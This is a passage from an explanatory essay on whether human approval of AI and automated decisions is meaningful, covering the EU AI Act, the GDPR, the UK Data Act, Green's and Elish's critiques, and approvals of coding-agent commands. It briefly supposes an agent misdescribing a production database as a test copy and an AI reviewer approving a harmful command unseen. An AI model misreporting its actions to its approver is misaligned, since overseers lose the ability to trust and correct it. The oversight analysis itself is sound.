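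An audit would catch an approver who can't explain what they approved, but not one who understands the system well and was tired when a bad command appeared. Planting test commands measures such lapses more directly and costs less per test. The two methods would work well together because an audit could help show whether someone who missed a planted command was inattentive or didn't understand it.

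### What European law requires of an overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls "automation bias".

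Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would have begun on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. In 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so neither article binds anyone yet.

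The list in Article 26 resembles a designed approval workflow, but neither article requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseer catches. An employer could appoint a trained person, give them authority and never discover that they miss most mistakes.

Teaching people about automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since the students in Skitka's study still followed many false instructions after training that explained the bias. An employer who wants to prevent errors would have to do more than warn overseers, for example by giving them evidence that does not come from the AI.

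For systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Keeping the checks separate matters because nurses who were supposed to double-check medicines often told each other what to expect.

### When human involvement counts as meaningful

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company can't avoid this rule by having an employee click "approve" as a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

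Courts have looked at what reviewers actually do. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard the cases of drivers Uber had removed from its platform for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge they had. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as the decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

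The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the United Kingdom's version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Companies may make most such decisions, but they must tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention. Stricter limits apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records. A British company whose reviewer only rubber-stamps decisions may therefore still be acting lawfully if it offers these safeguards.

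An incidental approver could pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose an AI system ranks job applicants, and a recruiter who happens to have the right login presses "send" on the rejections. Nobody has appointed or trained her to check the rankings. Even if her judgement is good, her employer would not meet Article 26 of the AI Act by relying on her.

The GDPR test depends more on what she does. If she reads the applications, has the authority to keep an applicant in and sometimes uses it, her involvement could well be meaningful. If she sends 400 rejections in ten minutes, it almost certainly isn't, even if her employer calls her a reviewer. She would be spending 1.5 seconds on each, close to the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on each denial.

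Neither the number of decisions the reviewer changes nor her approval rate can settle such a case. Regulators would need to know how long she spent and what information she had. Ideally, they would also know whether she noticed applications that the employer had deliberately misranked as a test.

Most approvals that software developers give agents fall outside both sets of rules. Resetting a database is not a decision about a particular person, and a coding assistant is not normally a high-risk system under the AI Act. If the database holds personal data, Article 32 of the GDPR requires appropriate security, including the ability to restore data after an incident. This gives companies a reason to keep backups and limit access, but it does not require a person to approve the agent's commands.

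### Do oversight rules make matters worse?

Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that requiring their oversight can make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable. For example, an agency criticized for a biased risk score can reply that a human makes the final decision, and so avoid asking whether it should use the score at all.

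The experiments in earlier sections mostly support his first objection, but not in every setting. Allegheny County's child-welfare workers partly made up for wrong scores, and Swedish radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it. Both groups had independent evidence and knew the work. A law requiring those conditions would be much better than one requiring only a human reviewer.

Green's second objection is harder to test, because it concerns what an agency would have done without the policy. The agency might have dropped the algorithm or used it with no human involved. In the second case, even weak oversight would have given some people a way to challenge a mistake.

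Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works, then submit both to public review before adopting the algorithm. He does not propose removing people from decisions. The process would take time, and a small agency might not be able to afford a trial. But it would place the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to rely on the human check, and that organisation is in the best position to test it. The same principle could apply to a company that presents a permission prompt as a safeguard.

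### Who takes the blame

When such a system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human, who may have had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a **moral crumple zone** because taking the blame protects the technology and its makers, much as part of a car collapses in a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it was closed because of a light on the control panel. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Later accounts put much of the blame on the operators. A developer who approves a command because the agent describes the database as a test copy is in a similar position. If the description is wrong, the incident report may record only that "the user approved it".

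The inspection formula shows why blame alone won't prevent such accidents. Blame increases *s*, the share of the loss that the approver bears. But if the approver has no way to discover the problem, *d* is zero and inspection is worth nothing to them, however large *s* becomes. They can only refuse everything or hope that nothing goes wrong.

One reply to Elish is that operators are sometimes careless and that accountability can make them more careful. It did so for Skitka's students, but not for professional pilots. Elish also studied a few well-known accidents, which can't show how often investigators blame the wrong person.

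In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver, whose phone had been streaming a television show, was looking away from the road. American accident investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for poor supervision and for doing too little about automation complacency. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had neglected a clear duty to watch the road, but decades of research had shown that people in her position tend to stop paying attention.

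Makers of coding agents also leave much of the responsibility with users. The first time someone selects Copilot's AI reviewer in VS Code, a dialog warns them and asks them to confirm. Microsoft says the feature "does not replace your judgment". This is honest about the product's limits, but a user who confirmed the warning months ago may have no chance to use their judgement when the reviewer approves a harmful command without showing it to them. Kunsman at Gusto accepts that he is "still responsible for what happens", but he checks each production command himself, so he has some control over the outcome.

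Bodkin and colleagues discuss Elish's concern in their proposal, which makes the team collectively responsible for understanding its work, protects its members from retaliation and requires the organisation to fix what an audit finds. A failed audit can still delay a release, and colleagues may resent whoever couldn't answer the question. But the delay is also a setback for the managers who decided how much AI-written work the team had to approve, and they can give the team more time.
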